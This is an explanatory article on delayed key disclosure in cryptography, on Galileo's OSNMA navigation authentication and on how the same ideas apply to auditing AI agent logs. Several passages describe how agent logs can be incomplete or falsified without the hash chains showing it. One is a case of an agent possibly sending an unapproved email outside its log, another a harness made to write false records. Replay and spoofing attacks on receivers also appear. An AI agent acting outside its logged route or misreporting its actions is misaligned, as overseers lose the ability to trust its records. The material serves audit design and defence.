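# Delayed key disclosure in satellite navigation and in AI evaluation and audit: how it works and what it guarantees

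## Background: commitments, authentication codes and forged signals

Delayed key disclosure is a cryptographic technique in which a sender broadcasts a message with a short authentication tag and publishes the key that checks the tag only after a fixed delay. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, uses it so that receivers can confirm where their navigation data came from. The service, OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication), has been operational since 24 July 2025, according to *From Testing to Operations*, a notice from EUSPA, the EU agency that runs it. Committing first and revealing later is also relevant to the oversight of artificial intelligence. A developer normally keeps the logs of its own AI system, so an outsider who reads them months later needs a way to know that nobody has rewritten them.

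The problem exists because whoever builds a system usually builds its record too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the developers of AI agents (systems that carry out long chains of actions on their own) responsible for logging, and states that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify those actions afterwards. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, and notes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle any particular claim.

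A log controlled by a single party is weak evidence, even when it has cryptographic protection. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes software that screens the work of genome-designing AI agents for biosecurity risks. In the released version, one administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it, so they could rewrite the log from any point onward and recompute the protection.

### Hashes and commitments

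A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one letter of the input gives an unrelated hash. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover an input from its hash or to find two inputs with the same hash, so for most purposes a hash identifies its input.

Take a forecaster who wants to show, after an election between candidates A and B, that she called the result in advance, but who does not want to influence the vote. On 1 March she writes "B will win" and publishes the hash of that sentence. This fails at once. There are only two likely predictions, so anyone can hash both sentences and see which one matches. She needs to mix in something that nobody can guess. She draws a long random number r, joins it to her message m, and publishes

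C = H(r ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined end to end". After the election she publishes r and m, and anyone can hash the pair again and compare the result with C.

The value C is a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) defines the two properties it must have. Hiding means that C reveals nothing about m. If r is 128 bits long, a rival testing the guess "B will win" has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values of r to try. Binding means that the forecaster cannot open C to a different message. To pretend she had predicted A, she would need another number r′ for which H(r′ ‖ "A will win") also equals C, and finding one is infeasible with a good hash function.

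Neither property shows when C was computed, so the forecaster could have computed it the morning after the vote. The date has to come from someone else, such as a newspaper that printed C on 1 March. For logs, the equivalent is anchoring, in which the log's keeper sends the log's current hash to an outside party that records when it arrived.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps a ledger of commitments for security flaws that its models find in open-source software. It publishes a hash of each finding while withholding the details to give the software's maintainers time to fix the flaw. The ledger listed 7,349 hashes on 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). After the waiting period for a finding, a reader can download the underlying document, hash it, and compare the result with the ledger entry, following the instructions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

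The ledger differs from the forecaster's recipe in its hash inputs and its dates. Anthropic's list of the fields that go into each hash does not include a random number. Hiding therefore depends on how hard it is to guess the whole document character for character, including the technical description and the steps to reproduce the flaw. That is probably hard enough for a text of this length, but it would not be for a one-line prediction. The dates are the weaker point, because the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. To get a date that does not depend on the company's word, an outsider needs a copy of the ledger that someone else saved at the time.

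A commitment can also tie a company to an AI model. Luck and colleagues describe an insurer that decides claims with a private model that an auditor has approved. A customer wants to know that the insurer has not secretly swapped it for another. The insurer publishes a commitment to the approved model, then supplies a zero-knowledge proof with each decision that the decision came from the committed model. Such a proof convinces the checker that a statement is true and discloses nothing else, so the customer can check which model was used without seeing it.

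### Authentication codes and signatures

A commitment alone does not show who made it, since anyone can publish a hash under the forecaster's name. Suppose she sells her predictions to one client, who wants to be sure that the messages come from her. The two agree on a secret key K. With every message she sends a tag, or message authentication code, which is a short value computed from the message and K. The client computes the tag from the received message and K, then checks that it matches the one she sent. Nobody without K can produce a valid tag for a new or altered message, so a match assures the client that she wrote it. The client could not use the tag to convince a judge, because the client also holds K and could have produced the tag.

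The arrangement fails with a thousand subscribers, because each of them needs K to check a tag. Anyone who has K can write "A will win", compute a valid tag and send it to the other 999 in her name. In *Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)*, Perrig, Song and colleagues (2005) conclude more generally that a broadcast needs an asymmetry in which every receiver can verify messages but none can generate them.

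In a digital signature scheme, the forecaster signs messages with a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one. Signatures also provide non-repudiation, which means that she cannot plausibly deny a signed message later, and a subscriber can show it to a third party as evidence against her.

Digital signatures are three to five orders of magnitude less efficient than shared-key cryptography, according to Perrig and colleagues, and most also take up a lot of room in a transmission. Satellite navigation has little room to spare because its messages are sent at very low data rates, as the European Commission's *Observer* (2025) points out. TESLA therefore uses more efficient tags and creates the asymmetry between sender and receivers by delaying disclosure of the key. Only the sender can make a valid tag while the key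 is secret, and the sender discloses it once receivers should already have the message. The keys come from a one-way key chain, in which each key is the hash of the next one to be disclosed.

### How a satellite receiver finds its position, and how others can fool it

A receiver needs both the navigation data from each satellite, which give the satellite's orbit and the state of its clock, and the timing of the signal itself. The satellite transmits a known code, and the receiver works out the signal's travel time from the moment the code arrives. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) likens this to counting the seconds between lightning and thunder. Multiplying the travel time by the speed of light gives the distance. Galileo's satellites orbit at 23,222 km, so the signal takes at least 77 milliseconds to arrive, and an error of one microsecond shifts the distance by about 300 metres.

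The satellites carry atomic clocks, while an ordinary receiver has a quartz oscillator like the one in a wristwatch. If the receiver's clock is off by an amount b, every distance that it measures is off by the same amount:

measured distance = true distance + c × b

where c is the speed of light. The receiver has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and b, which is why it needs at least four satellites.

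Civilian satellite signals have traditionally been unencrypted, with a public format. An attacker can therefore forge signals with false data, false timing, or both, and make the receiver calculate a position and time of the attacker's choosing (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *GalSAS-SDR-SIM*). In this attack, called spoofing, fake signals in the correct format overpower the real ones, which are very faint when they reach the ground. Jamming is a cruder attack that uses a burst of radio interference to leave the receiver with no usable signal. Reported cases of spoofing and jamming in Poland rose from roughly 1,900 in October 2023 to 2,732 in January 2025. The European Commission counts the two together, so the share of spoofing in that rise is unclear.

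In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine signals and transmits them again, so no data has to be forged. RDI (2019), the Dutch authority for digital infrastructure, uses the older word meaconing. If the attacker delays all the signals equally, the delay becomes part of b in the receiver's equations. The receiver then computes the position of the attacker's antenna, and its clock runs late. Different delays for different satellites shift the computed position away from the antenna.

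An authentication tag on the navigation data does not stop this, because a replayed signal carries genuine data and a genuine tag. Wang and colleagues note that such signals can still pass OSNMA's check. A receiver with a good clock can reject a replay that arrives very late, but not one that arrives within the clock tolerance. The European Commission therefore overstates the protection when it writes that receivers with OSNMA can reject replayed signals if they keep Galileo's time to within a given accuracy. A further Galileo service, the Signal Authentication Service, is in development to authenticate the ranging code as well. According to *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025), the vast majority of receivers do not yet support authentication.

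### Unaltered, complete and true

The replayed signal passes a valid check and still misleads the receiver, because the check covers the signal's data but not its timing. Records can mislead in a similar way. People easily confuse three claims about a record: that nobody has altered it, that nothing is missing from it, and that what it states is true.

The forecaster could exploit the confusion. Before the election she publishes ten commitments, five to "A will win" and five to "B will win", and afterwards she opens only the five that were right. Anyone can verify that the opened predictions are unaltered, but a wrong prediction would pass the same check. A reader who sees only the opened five will think she is a better forecaster than she is.

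A hash chain is the usual way to protect a log against alteration. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an early entry breaks every later link. To detect a chain that has been rewritten or cut short, an auditor needs a recent hash from an independent source. *BioFirewall* notes that the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so removing the latest entries leaves a shorter log that is still valid.

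A hash chain cannot reveal that an entry was never written. Zhao constructs a teaching case in which an AI agent emails documents for a firm. The signature and hash chain on the agent's March log both verify, and the log lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses. The firm's mail gateway, which other staff run, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

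Zhao also proves a general version of the point. In one possible history, the agent sent two emails, both with approval. In another, it also sent a third without approval, and its operator left that email out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log cannot soundly conclude that every email had approval. Signing the log or lodging its hash elsewhere does not help, because the missing entry was never in the log. Financial auditors have long tested separately for occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (the records include every event).

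*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) relies on the system's architecture to make the record complete. If every external action has to pass through a checkpoint that records it before carrying it out, an unrecorded external action should be impossible. The auditor then tests whether any action can bypass the checkpoint.

A valid hash chain does not show that a record is true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding agent's harness (the software that runs the model, calls tools for it and writes the record). They then made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as one should expect, because the harness computed it over whatever it had just written.

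Dai and colleagues also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply in which the model makes several tool calls at once, and its saved record omits both the reply and the rejection. For this or a related reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Nothing in those records was false, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a second record outside the harness.

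An early commitment still prevents a dishonest record-keeper from using hindsight. A developer can put false entries in a log, but must choose them before sending out the hash. It cannot later change the log to fit a subsequent accident or an investigator's questions. How much this helps depends on how soon the developer sends the hash and whose clock records its arrival.

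## How TESLA authenticates messages by releasing keys late

Suppose the forecaster with a thousand subscribers sends each forecast with a tag, keeps the key secret for two days, and then publishes it. On the day a forecast arrives, nobody else has the key, so nobody else can have made the tag. Once she publishes the key, every subscriber can check the tag.

Perrig, Canetti and colleagues proposed TESLA in *Efficient authentication and signing of multicast streams over lossy channels* (2000) for uses including internet radio and satellite data distribution. The sender and receivers all end up with the same key, and the sender's only advantage is having it earlier. That head start replaces the public-key signature on each message.

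### The Guy Fawkes protocol

An earlier scheme takes its name from the man who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. Anderson, Bergadano and colleagues, in *A New Family of Authentication Protocols* (1998), imagine a modern Fawkes who wants to send demands to a newspaper without anyone impersonating him. If he sends a secret codeword together with a demand, the police can intercept the letter, keep the codeword and substitute a demand of their own. He therefore publishes a commitment first:

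Z = h(M, h(X′), X)

Here h is a hash function, M is the message, X is the current codeword, whose hash Fawkes has already published, and X′ is the codeword for the next message. Once Z is public, he reveals M, h(X′) and X. A policeman who learns X at that point cannot use it to authenticate a different message, because Z already fixes the message that goes with it. Revealing h(X′) lets Fawkes authenticate the next message in the same way, so he can continue for as long as he likes.

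Everyone has to agree that Z was released before X. The protocol establishes this either with a timestamping service or by having a correspondent acknowledge each step before the next one. *Efficient and Secure Source Authentication for Multicast* (Perrig, Canetti and colleagues, 2001) objects that a timestamping service adds complexity and that a sender cannot wait for acknowledgements from a large audience. The protocol also fails if a single packet (one unit of transmission) is lost.

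Simple broadcast versions have the same weakness. Jakimoski (2007), in *Some Notes on the Security of the Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication*, describes one in which every packet carries a message, its tag, the key for the previous packet and a hash of the key for the next. Because broadcasters do not usually resend lost packets, a receiver that misses one never gets the hash of the next key and cannot verify the next packet or any that follow.

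### The one-way key chain

TESLA tolerates losses because its keys are related to one another. The sender picks the last key, K_N, at random and computes the others from it, going backwards:

K_i = F(K_{i+1})

F is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. RFC 4082, a 2005 specification by Perrig and colleagues, builds F from a pseudorandom function f, a keyed function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. It defines F(k) = f_k(0), the result of applying f with key k to the input 0. In practice, f can be a keyed hash function.

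The calculation ends at K_0, the root key. The sender signs K_0 with an ordinary digital signature, and each receiver verifies that signature once. The sender then uses the keys in reverse order of generation, so K_1 protects the first messages, K_2 the next, and so on up to K_N.

The sender must use the keys in the opposite order from how it generated them, because anyone who has K_5 can compute K_4, K_3 and the rest down to K_0, but cannot compute K_6. If the sender started with K_N, disclosing that key would let anyone compute every other key in the chain.

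The length of the chain limits how long the sender can broadcast before it has to generate and sign a new chain. A long chain takes little storage, because the sender can store about log₂ N of its N keys and recompute the others when it needs them. For a chain of a million keys, the sender stores about 20.

The sender computes tags with a separate tag key derived from K_i. This key is K′_i = F′(K_i), where F′(k) = f′_k(1) and f′ is also a pseudorandom function. Perrig and colleagues added this step because using one key for two cryptographic purposes can create a weakness.

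Jakimoski found that the precaution is not sufficient. The key that the sender discloses just before K_i is K_{i−1}, which equals F(K_i). An attacker therefore sees a value computed from K_i while K_i itself is still secret. The specification requires f, f′ and the tag algorithm each to be secure, but does not require them to be secure in combination. Jakimoski constructs a case in which f′ gives the same output for the input 1 as f gives for the input 0, so that

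K′_i = f′_{K_i}(1) = f_{K_i}(0) = K_{i−1}

The tag key for interval i now equals a chain key that the sender discloses one interval too early. An attacker can hold back a packet until the sender discloses K_{i−1}, forge its contents, and deliver it while the receiver still considers K_i secret. Jakimoski calls this implementation very unlikely and regards the basic design of TESLA as sound. To fix the flaw, the tag algorithm must also resist forgery by someone who knows F(K).

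### Sending, waiting and checking

The sender divides time into equal intervals of length T_int and assigns one key to each. It discloses a key d intervals after using it. A packet sent in interval i with message M contains

M ‖ i ‖ MAC(K′_i, M) ‖ K_{i−d}

where MAC(K′_i, M) is the tag. Each packet thus carries a new message that nobody can check yet, along with the key for messages that receivers already have. The overhead is small. The 2001 design needed about 20 bytes per packet, half for the tag and half for the disclosed key.

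A new receiver needs the signed root key, the start time, the values of T_int, N and d, and a limit on how far its clock can lag behind the sender's. When a packet arrives, the receiver follows four steps in a fixed order.

1. It notes the time and works out x, the latest interval that the sender could have reached. If x < i + d, the sender cannot have released K_i yet, and the receiver stores the message and its tag. Otherwise it discards them, because a late packet could be a forgery or just a slow delivery and the receiver has no way to tell.
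2. It checks whether the packet discloses a key that it does not already have.
3. It applies F to the new key repeatedly until it should reach a key that it has already verified. For a new key K_j and a verified key K_v, the test is whether F^{j−v}(K_j) = K_v, where the exponent is the number of times to apply F.
4. It derives the tag key from the new key and recomputes the tag of every stored message from that interval. It accepts the messages whose tags match and discards the others.

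Perrig and colleagues recommend setting d to ⌈2m / T_int⌉ + 1, where 2m is an upper bound on the round-trip time between the sender and any receiver, and the brackets mean rounding up. With intervals of 100 milliseconds and a round trip of at most 500 milliseconds, d is 6. A key stays secret for d − 1 whole intervals after the one in which the sender used it, so the disclosure delay Θ is (d − 1) × T_int, or 500 milliseconds here. Setting d = 1 would reduce Θ to zero, because the sender would release the key immediately after a message sent at the end of an interval.

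If the delay d is too short, receivers discard genuine packets that arrive late. If it is too long, they wait longer than necessary to check packets, but neither mistake lets forgeries through. Receivers must know the schedule, though, and Perrig and colleagues warn senders never to announce a change to it within the message stream. A receiver that missed the announcement would go on trusting tags under the old schedule after their keys had become public.

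The receiver also needs memory to hold packets while it waits for the key. At 10 megabits per second with a half-second delay, it may have to store about 625 kilobytes of unchecked packets, and an attacker can try to fill that space with junk. Some applications can use a message before checking it. A video player, for example, can show unchecked pictures, then stop and warn the viewer if the check fails.

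The 2001 paper describes a way to avoid most of the wait. The sender holds its messages back for one disclosure delay and puts a hash of a later message in an earlier packet. Once a receiver has authenticated the earlier packet, it can use the hash to check the later message immediately when that message arrives. If the earlier packet is lost, the receiver checks the later message using its own tag.

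### A chain of four keys and one lost packet

Suppose the forecaster sends one forecast a day from Monday to Thursday and discloses each key two days after using it, so T_int is one day and d is 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, let F square a number and keep the last two digits. She picks K_4 = 37 at random and computes:

- K_3 = 69, because 37² = 1369
- K_2 = 61, because 69² = 4761
- K_1 = 21, because 61² = 3721
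- K_0 = 41, because 21² = 441

She signs the root key, 41, and sends it to her subscribers before Monday. With numbers this small, a rival could try all hundred possibilities and find that 21, 29, 71 and 79 each lead to 41. Real keys are far too long for such a search. The example also leaves out the separate tag keys.

One subscriber never receives Wednesday's packet.

| Day | Forecast | Key used for the tag | Key disclosed in the packet | What the subscriber does |
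|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | M1 | K_1 = 21 | none | stores M1 and its tag |
| Tuesday | M2 | K_2 = 61 | K_0 = 41, already known | stores M2 and its tag |
| Wednesday | M3 | K_3 = 69 | K_1 = 21 | receives nothing |
| Thursday | M4 | K_4 = 37 | K_2 = 61 | recovers K_1, checks M1 and M2, stores M4 and its tag |
| Friday | none | none | K_3 = 69 | verifies the key, has no message to check with it |
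| Saturday | none | none | K_4 = 37 | checks M4 |

The lost packet contained K_1, which the subscriber needs to check Monday's forecast. On Thursday the key 61 arrives. The subscriber squares it and keeps the last two digits, which gives 21, then does the same to 21 and gets 41, the signed root key. This match confirms that 61 is genuine and that 21 is the missing K_1. The subscriber can now check the Monday and Tuesday forecasts.

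Wednesday's forecast is still lost, because the chain lets receivers recover keys but not messages. Friday's and Saturday's packets contain no forecast, but the forecaster has to send them because they carry the keys needed to check the forecasts from Wednesday and Thursday.

A rival needs key 61 to forge Tuesday's forecast, and only the forecaster has that key until Thursday. Thursday's packet reveals the key, so the rival can then compute a valid tag for any text. But the subscriber will reject a packet labelled "Tuesday" that arrives on Thursday, because its key is no longer secret.

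### Three conditions for accepting a message

*Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (Anderson, Lo and Walter, 2024) divides the security argument into three parts. (GNSS stands for global navigation satellite system, such as Galileo or GPS.) Message integrity means the tag matches the message and the disclosed key. Authenticity of the key, which the paper calls message authentication, means the disclosed key leads back through F to the root key that the sender signed. Receipt safety means the message and its tag arrived before the sender released the key.

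The forecaster's subscribers need all of these checks. If someone changes a word of Tuesday's forecast in transit, the tag will no longer match. If a rival tags a false forecast with a made-up key on Tuesday, the tag will match, but the key will not lead to 41. If the rival waits until Thursday and uses the real key, the tag will match and the key will lead to 41, so subscribers can detect the forgery only from its arrival time.

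An attacker has to break the tag algorithm, reverse F or forge the signature on the root key to defeat the checks on the tag and the key. These are standard cryptographic components, and Anderson, Lo and Walter assume they are secure. An attacker can defeat receipt safety without cryptanalysis by delaying the genuine packet until the key is public and computing a new tag. This works if the receiver's clock is slow enough to let the packet through. The receiver gets no warning, because every check passes. Perrig and colleagues call the timing check "by far the most delicate point" in an implementation.

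TESLA is designed to withstand an attacker who can read, drop, delay, resend and alter every packet. As long as receivers know the most their clocks can lag behind the sender's, a slow network may make them reject genuine messages but cannot make them accept forged ones.

Keeping the key secret until the message has arrived also makes very short tags workable. An attacker cannot test a guessed tag before sending it, and the rigid schedule of satellite messages allows only one attempt per message. According to Anderson, Lo and Walter, the tags proposed for satellite navigation are around 32 bits long. A random guess at a 32-bit tag succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

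### Why a stored transcript is not proof

Suppose that, a week later, a subscriber takes the forecaster to court over Tuesday's forecast. He gives the judge the signed root key, the forecast, its tag and the key 61. The judge squares 61 twice and gets 41, recomputes the tag, and finds that it matches.

This doesn't prove who wrote the forecast. The subscriber has had the key since Thursday, so he or anyone else who received Thursday's packet could have written a different forecast over the weekend and computed a valid tag for it. The judge can confirm message integrity and the key's authenticity, but not receipt safety, because the file contains no independent evidence of when the packet reached the subscriber. Perrig and colleagues acknowledge that each receiver can know that a stream is authentic "but cannot prove this to a third party".

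For an audit, this is the most important property of TESLA. An auditor who receives tagged log entries as they are made, and records their arrival times on an independent clock, can check them once the keys are released. If the entries, tags and keys instead arrive in one bundle a year later, the auditor can learn almost nothing from the tags, because whoever prepared the bundle could have computed them just before sending it. The signature on the root key remains valid, but it covers only the sender's commitment to a series of keys, not the messages.

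If the forecaster had signed Tuesday's forecast instead, the subscriber could have proved to the judge at any time that it came from her, because he cannot produce her signature himself. A TESLA tag stops providing that proof on the day she discloses the key. The signature would not show when she signed, however, since she could sign a forecast on Friday and date it Tuesday.

Independent evidence of the time can supply the missing proof. If a notary recorded the forecast and its tag on Tuesday, the judge knows that both existed while the key was still secret, so they must have come from the forecaster unless the key had leaked. The notary has to record the whole forecast or its hash, not just the tag, because once the key is public, an ordinary computer can try billions of alternative texts until one produces the same 32-bit tag.

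The receiver can postpone the check. Perrig, Canetti and colleagues point out in the 2001 paper that it can store packets with their arrival times and synchronise its clock with the sender's afterwards, provided its own clock has barely drifted in between. They suggest this for tracing network attacks, where the victim wants to authenticate routers' messages only after something has gone wrong. This works for the victim because it recorded the arrival times, but anyone else would have to trust those records.

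The Guy Fawkes protocol of Anderson, Bergadano and colleagues has the same problem. Once all the codewords are public, anyone can insert false content into a record of the exchange, and they describe the result as weaker than a signature but stronger than an ordinary shared-key tag. They suggest that each party keep its last codeword secret and reveal it only to a judge, or have a notary sign a hash of that codeword together with the transcript. Another option is to have a witness follow the exchange live. The international banking network SWIFT originally used a similar approach. Pairs of banks shared tag keys, which could not settle a dispute between them, so the network had several independently administered facilities log their messages.

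Some designers want old records to lose their value as proof. Mail servers sign outgoing email under a standard called DKIM, and a thief who publishes a stolen archive can use the signatures to show that the emails are genuine. *KeyForge* (2019) proposes a replacement in which the server publishes its signing keys after a set delay, so that anyone can forge old emails and a stolen one proves nothing. Off-the-Record Messaging, a protocol for private chat, publishes its old tag keys. Signal's *Simplifying OTR deniability* says this is presumably so that users can more easily deny a message that anyone could have forged. *KeyForge* also shows that signatures remain good evidence only while the private key stays private.

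In an early example from arms control, the users of delayed keys did want proof. In the 1970s, according to Anderson, Bergadano and colleagues, the American contractor TRW designed a system to authenticate sensor readings from missile silos, to help monitor the SALT 2 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. A Russian device encrypted each message, and an American device encrypted the result. The other side and outside monitors such as the United Nations received the keys only after all interested parties had logged the messages. Each party therefore already had its own copy when the keys were released, and nobody could use the keys to rewrite it.

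## How Galileo's OSNMA applies the scheme

OSNMA is a version of TESLA for a very slow channel. Galileo's open signal in the E1 frequency band carries 125 bits per second, and only 20 of those are available for authentication, sent as a 40-bit field every two seconds. The tags, the keys, the signed root key and the public key that verifies its signature all have to share that field.

The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Signal-in-Space Interface Control Document* (2022) defines the format. Satellites send their data in 30-second sub-frames, and each sub-frame is one interval of the key chain. Each sub-frame contains a series of 40-bit OSNMA fields. In each field, 32 bits belong to a message made up of tags and a key, for a total of 480 bits per sub-frame. The other 8 bits belong to a slower message with the service's status and the signed root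 key. The European GNSS Service Centre, Galileo's point of contact for users, lists issue 1.1, from October 2023, as the current version in its *Galileo OSNMA in force Reference Documents*, and says the update mainly added permitted sequences of tags.

### From navigation data to tag to key

Suppose satellite 11 starts sending its orbit and clock data at noon, Galileo time. The times below are accurate to a second or two.

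| Time | What satellite 11 sends for authentication | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 to 12:00:30 | tags and a key for earlier data | stores the new orbit and clock data |
| 12:00:30 to 12:00:51 | six tags, the first of them for its own new data | stores the tags |
| 12:00:51 to 12:01:00 | the key for the previous set of tags | checks older data |
| 12:01:00 to 12:01:21 | six more tags | stores them |
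| 12:01:21 to 12:01:30 | the key for the tags sent from 12:00:30 | checks the data from noon |

The tagged data include the satellite's orbit, the correction to its clock, a correction for the delay in the upper atmosphere, and flags for the satellite's health. The tag is

tag = first 40 bits of MAC(K, m)

where K is the secret key for that sub-frame, and m consists of the navigation data preceded by five short fields. These give the satellite that the data describe, the satellite that sends the tag, the time, the tag's position in the message, and the status of the service. An attacker therefore cannot take a genuine tag and attach it to another satellite's data or send it again in a later sub-frame, because the receiver would compute a different tag.

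A key takes up 128 of the 480 bits, leaving 352 for tags. Each tag takes 40 bits, plus 16 that mostly describe what it covers, so six tags fit. These lengths are from the operational configuration described in *Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix* (2024). The format also allows tags as short as 20 bits and keys of 96 to 256 bits.

OSNMA sends each key one interval after its tags, so d is 1. In the general TESLA scheme, this would reduce the disclosure delay Θ to zero, but OSNMA avoids that by always putting the tags before the key. The last tag ends about 21 seconds into one sub-frame, and its key begins about 21 seconds into the next, so Θ is 30 seconds.

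Some tags cover the same data but use a key that the satellites release ten sub-frames later, which makes the delay 330 seconds. These tags are for receivers whose clocks are too inaccurate for the normal delay. Another type of tag covers the figures for converting Galileo time into GPS time and UTC, the world's civil time standard.

Only some satellites send OSNMA data. There were 20 when the European Union published the interface document, and the group changes without notice. The others fill the field with zeros, and nearby satellites send tags for them. This is possible because all the satellites that send OSNMA data share one key chain and send the same key at the same moment. If a building blocks one of them, a receiver can take the key from any other. But a single leaked key would let an attacker forge data for the whole constellation until the key's scheduled disclosure.

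### From the key back to a trusted starting point

When the key arrives at 12:01:30, the receiver hashes it and compares the result with a key that it has already verified. The one-way function has two inputs that the basic TESLA design lacks:

K_i = first 128 bits of H(K_{i+1} ‖ t_i ‖ α)

Here t_i is the start of the sub-frame in which the satellites send K_i, and α is a random 48-bit value for the chain. With these inputs, every step hashes something different, so an attacker cannot prepare one table of hashes and use it against every key. OSNMA also leaves out the TESLA specification's separate tag key and computes tags directly from the chain key. The tag algorithm must therefore resist an attacker who knows a hash of the key, the requirement Jakimoski proposed.

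A receiver that has verified the previous key needs to compute only one hash to check the next, but one that has just been switched on may have to hash back to the root key. To limit the number of hashes, the operators sign a more recent key from the same chain at least once a day, and it serves as the new root. The receiver then needs at most about 2,880 hashes, one for each sub-frame in a day.

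The signature on the root key is 512 bits long, more than the whole 480-bit message of tags and keys, so signing every sub-frame's data would leave no room for anything else. The satellites send the root key and its signature in eight blocks, one per sub-frame. Collecting all eight from one satellite takes four minutes, but a receiver can finish sooner by combining blocks from several satellites, which send different blocks at the same time.

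The receiver also has to know that the public key is genuine, since an attacker could otherwise sign a false root key and supply a matching public key. It can download the public key from the Service Centre or receive it from the satellites, which broadcast it for 30 minutes every six hours. To check a broadcast key, the receiver uses a Merkle tree, a way of committing to many items with a single hash. The operators hash 16 messages, most of them future public keys, then hash the results in pairs to get eight hashes, then four, two and one, the Merkle root. Each public key comes with the four neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root. If the result matches the root stored in the receiver, the key was among the original 16 messages.

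| Item | Length | How the receiver gets it | What the receiver checks it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 40 bits | six from each transmitting satellite every 30 seconds | the navigation data and the key in the next sub-frame |
| Chain key | 128 bits | every 30 seconds, the same from all satellites | an earlier verified key or the root key |
| Root key | 128 bits, plus a 512-bit signature | in eight blocks over successive sub-frames | the public key |
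| Public key | 264 bits | by radio every six hours, or from the internet | the Merkle root, or certificates |
| Merkle root | 256 bits | from the internet or at the factory | certificates from the EU space programme |

If any check fails, the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) tell the receiver to discard the item and log the event. A tag can fail without an attack, because satellites occasionally send different values of one status flag on two frequencies and the tag covers only one of those values.

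The time a receiver needs after start-up depends on which keys it has stored. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document* (2025) gives 130 seconds for a first position from authenticated data if the receiver has the public key and a verified chain key, and 300 seconds if it has only the public key. Receivers should achieve these times in 95% of cases. A receiver that has neither key and cannot go online may wait up to six hours for the next broadcast of the public key.

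### Why a 40-bit tag is long enough

There are 2⁴⁰ possible tags, about 1.1 trillion, and an attacker without the key gets one guess per message. Anderson and colleagues add that the attacker cannot search for two messages with the same tag, because computing any tag requires the key. With the key, that search would take only about a million tries.

Fernández-Hernández, Ashur and Rijmen (2021), in *Analysis and Recommendations for MAC and Key Lengths*, calculate how the risk grows if the attacker keeps trying. The chance of at least one success is approximately

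P = N_d × N_b / 2^S

where N_d is the number of sets of data that the receiver checks per interval, N_b is the number of intervals, and S is the tag length in bits. Take an attacker who sends false data for four satellites in every sub-frame for an hour. That is 4 × 120 = 480 attempts. With 40-bit tags, the chance of success is about 1 in 2.3 billion per hour, so the attacker would have to continue for roughly 260,000 years on average. With 20-bit tags, the shortest that the format allows, the average wait would be about three months.

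This calculation assumes a lenient receiver that accepts each satellite's data separately. If several tags cover the same data, the receiver should require all of them to match, which makes guessing harder. An attacker who needs false data from two satellites in the same sub-frame has to guess two tags, which total 80 bits.

*Assessment of cryptographic approaches for a quantum-resistant Galileo OSNMA* (2023) raises the concern that, if tags are too short, an attacker could send a false message with one tag after another until one matches. OSNMA's fixed schedule prevents this attack if the receiver enforces the schedule. A receiver that accepted repeated attempts for the same slot would lose much of the protection.

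Keys have to be much longer than tags because an attacker can test guesses at a key in private. The attacker guesses a future key, hashes it repeatedly, and checks whether the result matches a key that the satellites have already disclosed. A correct guess would let the attacker forge every tag up to that key's date. At 128 bits, there are far too many possible keys to try.

Because the tags are short, each message has room for six. If OSNMA used the tag algorithm's full 256-bit output, only one would fit, and receivers would wait longer for authenticated data from enough satellites. No tag length protects against the key holder or a thief with an undisclosed key, since either can compute a valid tag for any data.

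### Replacing keys, and what happens if one leaks

The operators have to replace a key chain before it runs out and withdraw it if someone steals a future key. They notify receivers of both through the status fields in the signal. The overall status can be "test", "operational" or "don't use", and receivers must verify it against the signature on the root key at least once an hour.

A routine change of chain does not interrupt the service. For 24 hours before the change, the satellites announce that the chain is ending and alternately broadcast the signed root keys of the old and new chains. Receivers store the new root key in advance and discard the old chain at the changeover. The last tags before the changeover already use the new chain, because the satellites disclose the key for those tags after the changeover.

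Revoking a chain suspends the service for at least two hours. The satellites send a "don't use" status and a "chain revoked" flag, along with the root key of a replacement chain. Receivers must stop authenticating data and discard the old chain. Once the new chain is in use, the satellites change the status back to "operational" but keep sending the revocation flag for at least another 22 hours, so that receivers that were switched off can still detect the revocation.

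An attacker with a stolen chain might try to hide its revocation by replaying an old signed root key whose status is still "operational". But in normal operation, the satellites never send a root key more than a day old, so a receiver that knows the date can treat an older one as suspect.

The operators can also replace the public key, which normally lasts several years. Each new key has a higher number, and receivers reject keys with lower numbers, so a thief cannot bring a withdrawn key back into use. If the operators revoke a public key, they also replace the key chain. They expect to renew the Merkle tree only after ten years or more, and will publish the new root at least two years in advance.

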